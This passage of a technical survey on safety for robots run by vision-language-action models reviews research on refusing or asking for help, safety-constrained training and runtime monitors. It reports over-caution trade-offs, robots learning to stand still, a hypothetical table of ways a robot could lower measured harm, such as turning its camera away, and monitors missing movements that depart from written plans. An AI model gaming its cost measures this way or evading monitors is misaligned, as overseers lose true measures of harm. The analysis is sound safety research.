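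This allows the operation, but the planner now has to determine what would minimise harm. Before starting chest compressions, a robot would need to confirm that the person's heart had stopped, because the same force on a sleeping person's chest would be an assault.

Consent causes a similar problem. One generated constitution tells the robot to obtain consent before any action. Taken literally, this would prevent it from resuscitating an unconscious person. But if a conscious person refuses to be lifted out of bed, the robot should normally stop, even if the lift would be gentle and good for them. The planner can't decide such cases from the planned force or a single camera image. Users can also lie about their purpose, and the planner may have no way to check.

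It would be safer to decide as many of these cases as possible before the robot starts work. In an additional RoboGuard experiment, the researchers left out the privacy rule for a disaster-response robot, because it has to find victims, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. Similarly, a hospital could authorise a robot to perform chest compressions after testing it for that job, while a household robot could call an ambulance and fetch a defibrillator. The planner would still meet cases that nobody had anticipated.

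### Refusing, asking or proceeding

When a planner is unsure whether a step is safe, it can refuse, ask a person or proceed. Let $p$ be the probability that the step causes harm, $H$ the cost of that harm, $A$ the cost of asking and $R$ the cost of refusing. Proceeding has an expected cost of $pH$. If asking is cheaper than refusing and the person answers correctly, the planner should ask whenever

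$$pH > A.$$

If a burn is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, the robot should ask when the risk exceeds 0.1%. If the worst outcome is a mug on the wrong shelf, and that is only twice as bad as an interruption, the threshold rises to 50%.

This calculation requires reliable probabilities, and language models can be confident when they are wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this with KnowNo, an early method for calibrating requests for help. The planner writes several possible next steps, labels them with letters, adds "an option not listed here", and assigns a probability to each letter. The developer first runs it on $N$ example scenarios with known correct answers. For each one, the score is 1 minus the probability that the planner gave the correct option. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score in position

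$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable failure rate. In use, the planner keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$. If only one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks.

With 400 scenarios and an acceptable failure rate of 15%, the threshold is the 341st score. Suppose that score is 0.8, so the planner keeps options with a probability of at least 20%. Someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the planner gives the plastic bowl 65% and the metal one 25%, it keeps both and asks which to use. If it gives them 90% and 5%, it uses the plastic bowl without asking.

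The method guarantees that the robot will choose correctly in at least 85% of new scenarios on average, as long as they come from the same distribution as the examples and the person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues report that the robot needed 10 to 24% less help than with the other methods they tested. But the guarantee covers all scenarios together, so if children are present in 2% of them, the robot could fail in all of those and still meet the target. The planner also writes its options from a description of the scene, so nothing would prompt it to ask about a child whom the description leaves out. Sermanet and colleagues cite a more recent method, published by Lidard and colleagues in 2024, that uses sets of predictions about what a person intends to do.

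Caution also has drawbacks. People may stop using a robot that constantly asks questions or refuses requests, or they may turn off its safety features. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety prompts affect household tasks in simulation. The benchmark has 161 scenarios with 388 hazards, some of which appear only as the robot acts. For example, the robot may open a cabinet and find that the plate it needs is dirty. The robot must deal with each hazard at the right time, so wiping the plate after putting an apple on it counts as a failure.

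The researchers gave each planner a general reminder about safety, an instruction to identify hazards before planning, or a list of the actual safety conditions. Each cell shows the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed safely.

| Planner | General reminder | Identify hazards first | Given the safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% / 33.8% | 53.8% / 33.8% | 76.3% / 67.5% |
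| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% / 42.5% | 75.0% / 52.5% | 66.3% / 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% / 38.8% | 56.3% / 33.8% | 83.8% / 66.3% |

Across all the models tested, identifying hazards first raised the share of hazards handled correctly by 9.3 percentage points but lowered task completion by 9.4 points. The effect varied between models. GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks, but its rate of safe completion didn't change, so the net drop was in tasks it would have completed unsafely, which is a safety improvement. Gemini completed more tasks safely, while Claude completed fewer safely. The completion rates don't separate refusals from failed plans, so part of the drop in completion may come from poor planning instead of excessive caution.

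The last column suggests that the models mainly struggled to notice hazards. When Lu and colleagues supplied the safety conditions, GPT-4o and Gemini met over 90% of the conditions that applied. Drawing boxes around visible objects raised the share of hazards Gemini identified before planning from 47.8% to 65.7%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and no people moved through the simulated homes, so the results don't show how well a current planner would notice a running child.

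### How perception limits the benefit

The safety outcome that rules and plan checks can support is that the robot accepts fewer dangerous plans, provided it perceives the scene correctly. A developer should therefore measure perception separately. Let $m$ be the share of dangerous situations in which the map omits the hazard, $g$ the rate of unsafe plans with a correct map and the guard on, and $u$ the rate without the guard. If the guard does nothing when the hazard is missing, the overall rate is

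$$(1-m)\,g + m\,u.$$

If the maps in RoboGuard's simulated tests were accurate, the results for manipulated requests give an unsafe-plan execution rate of $g = 2.3\%$ with the guard and $u = 92.3\%$ without it. If a robot's map omitted the hazard 5% of the time, the overall rate with the guard would be 6.8%, about three times the reported figure. Halving the number of missed hazards would lower it to about 4.6%, while halving the guard's own failures would lower it only to 5.7%.

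## Training the action model to avoid harm

Even when the planner has a correct map and a safe plan, the VLA can carry out the plan dangerously, for example by swinging a hot pan past a child's face on the way to the table. Checking the plan won't catch this because the plan doesn't specify the swing. Developers can train the VLA to move more safely using preference training, which they borrow from chatbots, or constrained reinforcement learning, which roboticists were already using on smaller models.

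### From preferred answers to preferred movements

Preference training for a chatbot uses pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. A common version, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

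A robot's output is a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of observations and movements. Its probability depends on both the model and the room, since the room determines what the camera sees after each movement. But the room behaves the same way whichever version of the model is running, so its part cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi(\tau\mid l)}{\pi_0(\tau\mid l)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid o_t,l)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid o_t,l)},$$

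where $a_t$ is the movement at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation and $l$ the instruction. The chatbot formula therefore works for any VLA that assigns probabilities to its movements, as token-based VLAs do.

GRAPE, a method from 2024, applied this to OpenVLA. It runs the VLA several times on a task and ranks the resulting trajectories automatically, so nobody has to watch pairs of videos. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and proposes points to track, such as the gripper, the mug's handle and an obstacle. GRAPE calculates a penalty for each stage from the positions of these points. It then combines the penalties with whether the task succeeded and the probability the VLA assigned to its movements.

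*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says GRAPE mainly aims to improve task performance and generalization, while *SafeDojo* (2026) lists it among methods that incorporate safety. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a developer can include collisions in GRAPE's cost function. But safety is then one term in a single score, so a trajectory that finishes the task after a near miss may rank above one that stops safely.

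Rankings also don't record whether either trajectory is acceptable. If one passes 5 centimetres from a child and the other passes at 10, the second is ranked higher, although both are unacceptable. And because rankings compare whole trajectories, if only one of 200 movements was dangerous, training lowers the probability of the other 199 too.

Automatic scoring works best in a simulator, which can report every contact, distance and force. A person watching a video of a real robot can often tell which hand came closer to a child, but not how hard it pressed on a table. Simulation is also necessary because training needs examples of the behaviour it should discourage. On one of Zhang and colleagues' two simpler tasks, the model they started from committed more than 13 violations per episode. They trained for 15 million steps on each of these tasks, which would take a real robot 174 days per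 task at one step a second without a break.

### A limit on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning gives safety its own limit. Its standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the robot is in some state, makes a movement, and receives a reward $r_t$ for progress and a cost $c_t$ for harm, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and movement. Training should find the policy $\pi$ (the model's way of choosing movements) that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit $b$:

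$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le b.$$

The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count less. With several kinds of harm, each can have its own cost and limit.

Engineers usually solve this in its Lagrangian form, which turns the limit into a price:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big).$$

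The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the software compares the measured average cost $\hat J_c$ with the limit and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(\hat J_c-b)\big).$$

With a limit of 2, an average cost of 5 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the penalty weight rises by 0.15 per round. Once the average cost falls below 2, the weight falls too, and riskier movements become worthwhile again.

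Because the limit applies to average cost, it can allow rare but serious harm. Suppose two robots each complete 100 episodes, and ignore discounting. One brushes against a cupboard once per episode, at a cost of 1 each time. The other has 99 clean episodes and one in which it presses a person against a wall for 100 steps, at a cost of 1 per step. Both average 1 per episode and meet a limit of 1, but the average over the worst 1% of episodes is 1 for the first robot and 100 for the second. The share of episodes with any violation can also mislead, since it is 100% for the first robot and only 1% for the second. A developer would need to report all three measures and assign different costs to contact with a cupboard and contact with a person.

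Discounting can also understate harm that occurs late in an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 200 steps in counts 13% as much as one at the start.

### Training around household hazards

SafeVLA applied this method to a mobile robot in simulated homes. Zhang and colleagues drew on 150,000 generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects, and defined five kinds of hazard:

- corners where the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly
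- obstacles it has seen but that are no longer in view
- fragile objects close to the one it should pick up
- objects in precarious positions, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- dangerous equipment, such as a stove that is on

Each violation added 1 to the cost. The starting model, SPOC, had learned by imitation in simulation. It chooses among 20 preset movements, so its output is much coarser than π0's. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, then the average cost per episode. The first two columns of results come from FLaRe, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, with and without a penalty for violations.

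| Task | Reward for success only | With a penalty subtracted | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

Total violations across the three tasks fell by 84% compared with training for success alone, and the average success rate rose by about 3 percentage points. The robot was therefore safer and no less useful, at least in these homes. However, Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's violations, not at a level that would be acceptable in a home. For finding an object, that limit allows about 2.3 violations per episode.

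They also checked the highest-cost episodes, which an average can hide. They report that SafeVLA eliminated episodes with a cost above 10. This is unlikely to be true of the hardest task, where the average cost is 8.1, so the result probably describes an easier one. On tasks that were almost impossible, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2 and FLaRe's was 71.7. SafeVLA often explored for a while and then stopped moving, whereas the baselines kept colliding with things.

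Zhang and colleagues conclude that SafeVLA's safety is largely independent of whether it completes its task, but safety cost and success had a correlation of −0.18, compared with −0.39 for FLaRe. They treat this as no correlation because its p-value of 0.014 is above their 1% significance threshold, though it is below the more common 5% threshold.

### Separating the task from recovery

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) object that a penalty for safety violations affects training everywhere, even where the robot is in no danger. The penalty can make the robot overly cautious in an empty room and still leave some violations near an obstacle. They train a second network, a critic, to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state, an idea from reachability analysis in control engineering. When the estimate is above a threshold, training uses only the task reward.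 Otherwise, training adjusts the robot's movement only to make the situation safer. The robot would learn to carry the pan efficiently when it is far from the child and to back away when it is too close.

The critic needs a safety score for every camera image, and labelling millions of images by hand is impractical. ShieldVLA instead has a vision-language model rate each image from 0 to 1 on several questions. Two of the environments use five questions, weighted as follows: how close the nearest obstacle is (5), whether the robot is heading for it (4), whether they are touching (5), how hidden the obstacle is (2), and how little room there is to manoeuvre (3). The danger score is the weighted sum of the ratings, so ratings of 0.8, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.6 give 10.8 out of a possible 19. Tayal and Nambi then calibrate the scores with one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.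 The vision-language model is needed only for training.

They tested the method in five simulated environments, with 200 episodes in each, and retrained SafeVLA for comparison. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without any violation, which is a stricter standard than in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Each cell again shows success and average cost.

| Environment | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
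|---|---|---|
| Simple car among obstacles | 22% / 2.7 | 32% / 1.3 |
| TurtleBot in a cluttered room | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.9 |
| Household robot, navigation | 59% / 1.8 | 68% / 1.4 |
| Household robot, fetching | 34% / 9.0 | 49% / 5.5 |
| Franka arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.5 |

Tayal and Nambi report a 57% lower cost on average and a success rate 0.13 higher. The table supports the success figure, but the five cost reductions average 47%, and the total cost is 55% lower. The improvement is still large, but even ShieldVLA finished without a violation in fewer than half of the Franka episodes.

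Most of the safety gain seems to come from the better danger signal rather than from separating task and recovery. When Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic and ratings on the TurtleBot but went back to penalizing safety cost, the cost was 7.8, compared with 6.9 for the full method and 14.6 for SafeVLA. The success rate was only 33%, no better than SafeVLA's, so the separation mainly helped the robot finish more tasks.

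### Learning from predicted collisions

*SafeDojo* avoids collisions during reinforcement learning by having the VLA practise in a world model that predicts camera images. It trains the world model and a collision predictor on 1,500 simulated trajectories for each set of tasks, half of which include collisions. The VLA is a version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs tokens.

For each starting scene, the VLA proposes 16 trajectories. One network scores the predicted images for progress on the task. Another estimates the probability of contact at each step, and the cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest probabilities. SafeDojo then compares each trajectory with the other 15. Let $A^r$ and $A^c$ be the number of standard deviations by which its reward and cost exceed the group's average. Training reinforces trajectories with a high value of

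$$A = A^r - \eta A^c,$$

where $\eta$ is the price of cost. A trajectory one standard deviation better at the task and two worse on safety scores $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ with a price of 0.2, so training makes it more likely. With a price of 0.6 it scores $-0.2$, and training discourages it.

The penalty weight is meant to adjust itself during training, but its starting value still strongly affected the results. On one task, the robot completed 38% of episodes without a collision when the weight started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. SafeDojo attributes this to the small number of training updates, between 20 and 100.

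They tested the result on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles. At one level, the obstacles stood close to the target object, as in training. At the other, they stood farther away along the arm's path, a placement not used in training. The last column averages the published results over the 16 tasks at each level.

| Obstacles | Model | Task completed | Completed without collision | All episodes without collision |
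|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Before reinforcement learning | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| | SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| | SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |
| New positions | Before reinforcement learning | 52.1% | 43.4% | 70.6% |
| | SafeVLA | 56.5% | 49.5% | 75.9% |
| | SafeDojo | 57.0% | 49.6% | 73.8% |

SafeDojo's developers emphasise its 8-point lead over SafeVLA in tasks completed without a collision. The last column shows that almost all of this lead comes from completing more tasks, since the two models collided about equally often. SafeDojo collided slightly more often than SafeVLA when obstacles were in new positions. The comparison is less certain because the developers ran SafeVLA's method themselves, on a different VLA from the one it was designed for.

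For the version of SafeDojo that its developers chose, the world model also predicted a cost of 0.10, half the limit of 0.2, yet the robot still hit something in over a quarter of the episodes. The developers say that a predicted cost within the limit does not establish that the robot's real cost is within it.

SafeDojo was also tested on real Franka arms, in five tasks with a box in the way and ten trials per task. It completed 70% of the trials without touching the box, compared with 36% for SafeVLA and 10% for the model before reinforcement learning. Training for these tests added 50 collision-free demonstrations of each task on the real robot, while every unsafe example came from simulation. With 50 trials in all, SafeDojo's true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. This is still the strongest hardware result among these methods, and it suggests that some of what a VLA learns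 from simulated collisions transfers to a real arm.

### When a lower cost means less movement

ShieldVLA and SafeDojo both assume that a network can detect danger from images before contact. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested this assumption in driving simulators, using small networks instead of VLAs. They added scores from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a sentence, to ordinary constrained reinforcement learning. Images that matched descriptions of safe driving added to the reward, and those that matched descriptions of a crash were meant to increase the weight of the penalty for violating safety constraints.

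In the hardest setting of one simulator, the share of catastrophic episodes, defined as those whose cost exceeded four times the limit, fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. In the easiest setting it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, and Tetteh and Fleming could not identify the cause. The medium setting and a second simulator showed no clear change. The size of the improvement in the hardest setting is uncertain, because two sets of runs with the same settings differed by 8 points.

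Tetteh and Fleming examined the 40 steps before contact in a simulated race and found that none of the scores rose, as they would have if they indicated danger. The crash score also had almost no influence on training. The software averaged it over 20,000 steps before adjusting the penalty, which would erase the timing of even a perfect warning.

Some of the apparent safety came from driving less. In the hardest setting, 28.6% of the episodes with CLIP had no cost but also very little reward, compared with 5.2% without CLIP. In the race, none of the 1,000 test episodes completed the first of seven stages, and the training methods with the lowest cost were mostly those whose cars travelled the least.

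CLIP is much weaker than the vision-language model behind ShieldVLA, and ShieldVLA's questions about distance and heading are better suited to early warning, so these results don't show that ShieldVLA's scores fail to anticipate danger. They do suggest a simple check for any such system, plotting the score over the seconds before each collision. ShieldVLA's results show a milder version of the other problem. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the ratings with a plain collision label, the Franka arm's cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but its success rate fell from 45% to 25%.

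A robot can learn to do nothing if the penalty for harm is too high. Suppose that carrying a pan to the table succeeds 60% of the time, earns a reward of 1 when it succeeds, and causes an average of 2 units of harm per attempt. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of harm, carrying the pan is worth $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, and standing still is worth 0. In principle, the penalty will fall once the robot stops having collisions, and carrying the pan will be worth attempting again when the penalty is below 0.3. But by then the robot may have stopped trying the movements it would need to discover this.

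A robot that exploits a flawed cost function by standing still is easy to notice, but other exploits would look like good performance, as in these hypothetical examples with the same pan.

| What the cost measures | What the robot could learn |
|---|---|
| Contact with a person | To pass a centimetre from the child at full speed |
| Force at the wrist sensor | To push obstacles aside with its elbow |
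| Collisions visible to its own camera | To turn the camera away or block its view with the pan |
| Violations before the episode ends | To put the pan down within the child's reach, since the burn comes later |

A robot can learn to lower the measured harm without reducing the actual harm, even if it has no intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever lowers the measurement. A developer can check for this by measuring harm in a second way that is not used in training, such as with a camera in the corner of the room, and by comparing harm only between robots that made similar progress.

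### Whether refusals survive robot training

Many chatbots refuse to help someone hurt a child. A VLA built from the same kind of model might still make the movements. The usual training objective gives little reason to expect otherwise. As Li and colleagues set out, most VLAs learn by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\Big]$$

over demonstrations, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $o_{\le t}$ for everything it has observed so far. The loss is low when the model copies the operator, who normally does what the instruction asks. The data therefore contains few or no cases in which the right response to an instruction is to keep still.

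Some VLAs may be built on models that rarely refused harmful requests even before fine-tuning. Google released PaliGemma, the basis of π0, as a starting point for fine-tuning, not as a chat assistant. For chatbots that do refuse such requests, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the data is harmless.

The evidence from models that act is indirect. Shayegani and colleagues found that refusals trained in text didn't carry over to marking locations on an image. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAlign*, found that skill at reasoning in language didn't reliably carry over to movement either. They built VLAs from several vision-language models specially trained to reason about robots, and the model with the best reasoning scores, RoboBrain 2.0, produced the worst VLA. When they instead rewarded a model for reasoning that led to accurate movements,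 the VLA built from it improved. Refusals trained in language may also fail to carry over to a robot's movements, but Kim, Park and colleagues didn't test refusals.

A direct test would give harmful instructions to the original model in text and to the finished VLA on a simulated robot. If the VLA stays still, it may be refusing the instruction or failing to understand it. To distinguish the two, each harmful instruction, such as pouring water onto a laptop, would need a harmless counterpart with the same objects and movements, such as pouring the water into a cup. The VLA would count as refusing only if it carried out the harmless instruction and not the harmful one.

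If the action model doesn't retain its refusals, developers could add demonstrations in which the arm stays still or puts down what it is holding. The model might not generalize from these demonstrations, because π0.5 often ignored instructions not to do a task, so developers should still rely on the planner to refuse harmful requests.

### The hazards a robot has trained on

A developer who uses these methods can reasonably claim that the robot will commit fewer violations of the kinds it met in training, though the evidence comes mostly from simulation. To test how much the training hazards matter, Zhang and colleagues repeated their procedure in simple one-room scenes without hazards. On the full navigation test, cost rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. The simple scenes were also less varied, so the hazards may not account for the whole difference. Altering the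 colours in the fetching task also raised SafeVLA's cost, from 9.0 to 15.3.

The claim doesn't yet extend to people, such as the child in the kitchen. SafeVLA's five kinds of hazard don't include people, and the obstacle in SafeDojo's hardware trials was a stationary box. Zhang and colleagues ran their trained model on a two-armed robot and report effective obstacle avoidance, but they give no collision rate, and separate software first converted the camera images into object positions. *VLSA* (2025) raises the more basic objection that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective, so nothing in even a well-trained VLA enforces a limit while the robot is moving.

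## Detecting unsafe behaviour while the robot acts

Even a VLA trained to avoid collisions will still cause some, so the robot also needs a runtime monitor. A monitor can check the written reasoning that some models produce, the VLA's activations, the action chunk the robot is about to carry out, or the scene around the robot.

| What the monitor reads | What it catches | What it misses | Time per check |
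|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A bad plan stated in words | A movement that departs from the words | A fraction of a second to several seconds |
| Activations | Patterns that resemble earlier failures | Hazards that the VLA hasn't perceived | Under a millisecond, but only once per chunk |
| Action chunk | Jittery, contradictory or frozen movement | A smooth, confident mistake | Under a millisecond for one chunk, about 20 for many samples |
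| Scene | Visible mistakes, people coming close | Anything out of view, and most early signs | Milliseconds for a distance sensor, seconds for a large vision-language model |

Most monitors built for VLAs detect task failure rather than danger, because their training labels record only whether the robot finished the task. If a robot swings a hot pan past a child's face and then sets it on the table as instructed, the run counts as a success, and the monitor learns to treat such runs as normal. The same methods could work with labels for harm, but few recordings of harm exist. The results below therefore measure how well monitors detect a robot dropping objects, missing them or getting stuck, which covers only some of the ways it can hurt someone.

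### Reading the model's written reasoning

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes a version for robots. The researchers used other pretrained models to annotate existing robot recordings with text about the plan, the current sub-task, the next motion and the relevant parts of the image. They then trained a VLA to generate this text before each movement. Generating so much text each time can slow the robot considerably.

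Some later models write less often. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 to alternate between text and movement. The model writes the whole plan, what it has done so far and what it needs to do next, then moves until it is ready to write again. A second language model could read each entry and stop the robot before a step such as "put the metal bowl in the microwave". A step usually takes several seconds, which leaves time for this check.

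Checking a model's written plan is useful only if the robot follows the plan, and often it doesn't. Wu and colleagues found that, on the ten long LIBERO tasks a model had trained on, its text was always correct and most failures came from the movement. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup but the arm took the cream cheese, an error that a monitor reading only the text would have missed.

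Wu and colleagues therefore compare the movement with the text before the robot acts. For each written step, the VLA generates ten candidate sequences of movements, and a simulator runs them. GPT-4o then judges whether a sequence achieved the step, using the first image of the episode, the predicted final image and the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. With ten candidates, inference reportedly took 347 milliseconds. The robot completed 94 to 97% of the familiar tasks, but only 45% when the researchers changed the camera viewpoint and the background, which was still over 17% better than the next-best method.

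These results come from simulation, where the researchers could predict each outcome by running copies of the same simulator. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed virtual copy of the room, and the check would be only as good as the predictions. GPT-4o also receives only the first and last images, so it would approve a motion that carries a pan past a child's face on the way to the right spot. The method was designed to make the robot carry out the step it wrote, which is safe only if that step is safe.

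A robot's movement may match the step its model wrote without being caused by it. The model could write "pick up the soup" and reach for the soup only because the scene resembles its training data. A developer could test this by changing the written step to "pick up the butter" and running the robot again. If the arm still goes to the soup, the text is a poor guide to what the robot will do next.

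*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that longer or more explicit reasoning doesn't by itself improve a robot's performance. Reasoning helps when the training text is reliable and relevant to the action, and when it shapes the model's internal representations instead of adding to what it must output. The model built on this principle uses reasoning dropout, which normally means leaving the reasoning text out of some training examples. This may improve performance but make monitoring harder, because a model that has learned the reasoning in training may no longer need to write it out while it runs.

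### Planning without words

A system that plans in a latent world model, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, has no written plan. A monitor can still read the goal image and the proposed movements, and it can check whether the arm would leave its permitted area. Checking what the plan means is harder, because the predicted scene is described by a few thousand numbers. To detect a hazard from those numbers, the monitor needs a probe trained on labelled examples of that particular hazard, whereas a language model given the sentence "pour water into the pan of burning oil" can recognise a hazard that no developer listed.

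The same is true of any VLA that outputs only movements, which is why most work on monitoring VLAs uses activations or action chunks.

### Reading activations

Researchers had already used probes to detect false statements by language models, and *SAFE* (2025) applies the idea to robot failures. Its developers ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on many tasks, saved the activations from the last layer, and labelled each run as a success or a failure. They then trained a small network $g$ on the activation vector $e_\tau$ from each time step $\tau$. In the simpler of their two versions, the failure score at time $t$ is

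$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each term to between 0 and 1. The score rises faster when the activations resemble those of failed runs, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The other version uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. Both take less than a millisecond.

The developers measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 50% is chance. On simulated tasks that the monitor hadn't trained on, its simpler version averaged 78%, and the best existing method averaged 74%. Methods that use output-token probabilities, which are common for chatbots, averaged 54 to 62%. In this case, the chatbot method that uses activations transferred to robots much better than the methods that use token probabilities.

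The hardware results were weaker. The developers ran π0-FAST on a Franka arm and collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. On the tasks held out from training, no method scored above 64%. The developers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. In the two failed hardware runs they illustrate, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or after the object had slipped out of the gripper.

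A monitor's test results can also be misleading. LIBERO stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs last longest, and a monitor that only counted time could separate them perfectly from successful ones. *SAFE* prevented this by scoring all runs of a task at the same time step.

### Comparing successive action chunks

A VLA usually replans before it has used up its action chunk, so two successive chunks partly cover the same moments. If one chunk goes to the left of an obstacle and the next goes to the right, the robot may hit the obstacle. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used this to build Sentinel, an early monitor for smaller robot models. At each replanning step $i$, Sentinel samples many possible chunks and measures the distance $D$ between the old and new distributions over the shared moments. It adds up the distances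 over the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} D\big(\text{old plan}_i,\ \text{new plan}_i\big).$$

Comparing chunks catches erratic movement but not a robot that smoothly puts an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. In simulated tests where most failures involved smooth movement, comparing chunks caught 44% of the failures, and combining the two methods caught 93%. The video was essential, because GPT-4o classified every run as a failure, including the successful ones, when it received only a single image.

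Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair, in ten successful and ten failed runs.

| Monitor | Failures detected | Successful runs without an alarm | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of chunks | 80% | 90% | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o with video | 90% | 100% | 12.9 s |
| Both | 100% | 90% | 9.6 s |

The 100% detection rate is based on only ten failures, so the true rate could be as low as about 74%. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, longer than its average detection time, so the times in the table presumably exclude that wait. A newer model may well be faster. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and isn't designed to predict them.

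Comparing action chunks works better on some VLAs than on others. In tests reported in *SAFE*, comparing ten chunks per step scored 85% on new LIBERO tasks with π0-FAST but 48%, no better than chance, with π0. Sampling ten chunks also made π0 take 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long.

Comparing the single chunks that the VLA generates anyway takes less compute. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) measure the average distance between the unused part of the last chunk and the start of the new one. They also measure the size of the movements, since very small ones suggest a frozen robot and very large ones suggest flailing. They use these signals as rough labels to pretrain a monitor that reads activations, then ask people to label only the runs where the monitor's predictions are least certain.

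*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines chunk consistency with a score for activations that are unlikely under the training data, and it needs no recordings of failures. The second score could cause false alarms, because something unusual, such as a new set of plates in a home, isn't necessarily unsafe. In one of Sentinel's simulated tests, three monitors that detect unfamiliar images raised an alarm in every run with boxes of new sizes, even though the robot closed 41% of the boxes.

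### Training a monitor to warn earlier

Suppose a robot drops a pot at step 60 of a 100-step run. *SAFE* labels all 100 steps as failure. Ma and colleagues argue that because the robot was behaving normally at first, these labels blur the boundary between normal behaviour and failure, and the alarm comes too early or too late. They label only the steps from 60 onwards as failure.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, do nearly the opposite, training their monitor only on steps up to 60. They argue that activations from after the drop teach a monitor to recognise a run that has already failed rather than one that is about to fail. The first approach is suited to finding when a failure began, and the second to preventing it.

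The researchers' monitor, VLA-TuG, uses a recurrent network to read the activations of π0.5 or GR00T N1.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled the start of each failure in the recordings, for about one cent per failed run. The table shows the share of failures that each monitor detected before or as they began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random would score roughly 20%. All columns are for tasks the monitors hadn't trained on, and a dash means the researchers give no result.

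| Monitor | LIBERO, π0.5 | New skills in simulation | Real robot | Added time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG, trained on steps before the failure | 47.9% | 39.0% | 25.8% | 0.12 ms |
| Recurrent monitor trained on whole runs | 34.9% | 30.1% | 25.1% | 0.07 ms |
| Monitor pretrained on chunk signals | 36.2% | 19.6% | – | 0.03 ms |
| Comparison of sampled chunks | 36.4% | 21.5% | – | 21.3 ms |

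VLA-TuG was the best of the nine monitors tested in four of six settings, though not on LIBERO with GR00T. Podolinsky and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and the test rewards early warning, which some of the other methods weren't designed to give. In the real-robot results, which matter most for safety, both monitors were only slightly better than chance on new tasks. VLA-TuG reached 47.6% on the real tasks it had trained on.

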